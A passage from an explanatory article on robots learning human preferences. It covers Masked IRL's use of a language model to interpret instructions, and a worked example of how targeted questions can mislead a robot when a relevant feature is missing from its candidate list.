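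If the person only says "Stay away", the language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path. A detour around the table suggests that they meant the table. The model's suggestions included the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. A robot that acted on the wrong interpretation could learn to ignore the object the person had in mind.

Masked IRL outperformed an earlier method for learning from language and demonstrations by up to 15%, and the earlier method needed about 4.7 times as much data to match it. Masked IRL also worked on a real robot arm, with demonstrations from two experts. It makes better use of the 19 numbers but does not add new ones. If those numbers did not include the person's position, the language model would have nothing suitable to mark when the instruction was to stay away from the person.

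### Asking about the wrong feature

Both papers by Merker and colleagues assume that the robot's list of candidate features includes everything that matters, so neither method can find a feature that isn't on the list.

A targeted question can make things worse when a feature is missing. Suppose someone wants the robot to keep the cup away from both the laptop and their body, but cares more about their body. The robot has a feature for the laptop but none for the person. It says it is uncertain about the laptop and offers two trajectories, one that passes close to the laptop and far from the person, and another that does the reverse.

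The person may pick the first one to protect themselves, even though they were asked to focus on the laptop. The robot assumes only the laptop influenced the answer. If the laptop feature is 2 for the first trajectory and 0 for the second, and β is 1, someone with a weight of 1 on the laptop would make this choice only 12% of the time. Someone indifferent to the laptop would make it half the time. Each answer like this favours indifference by about 4 to 1, and three favour it by about 74 to 1.

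The person does care about the laptop, so the robot's questions have made it confident in a wrong weight. FERL's β check might have led the robot to ask for feature traces instead, but neither paper's method runs such a check before choosing a question.
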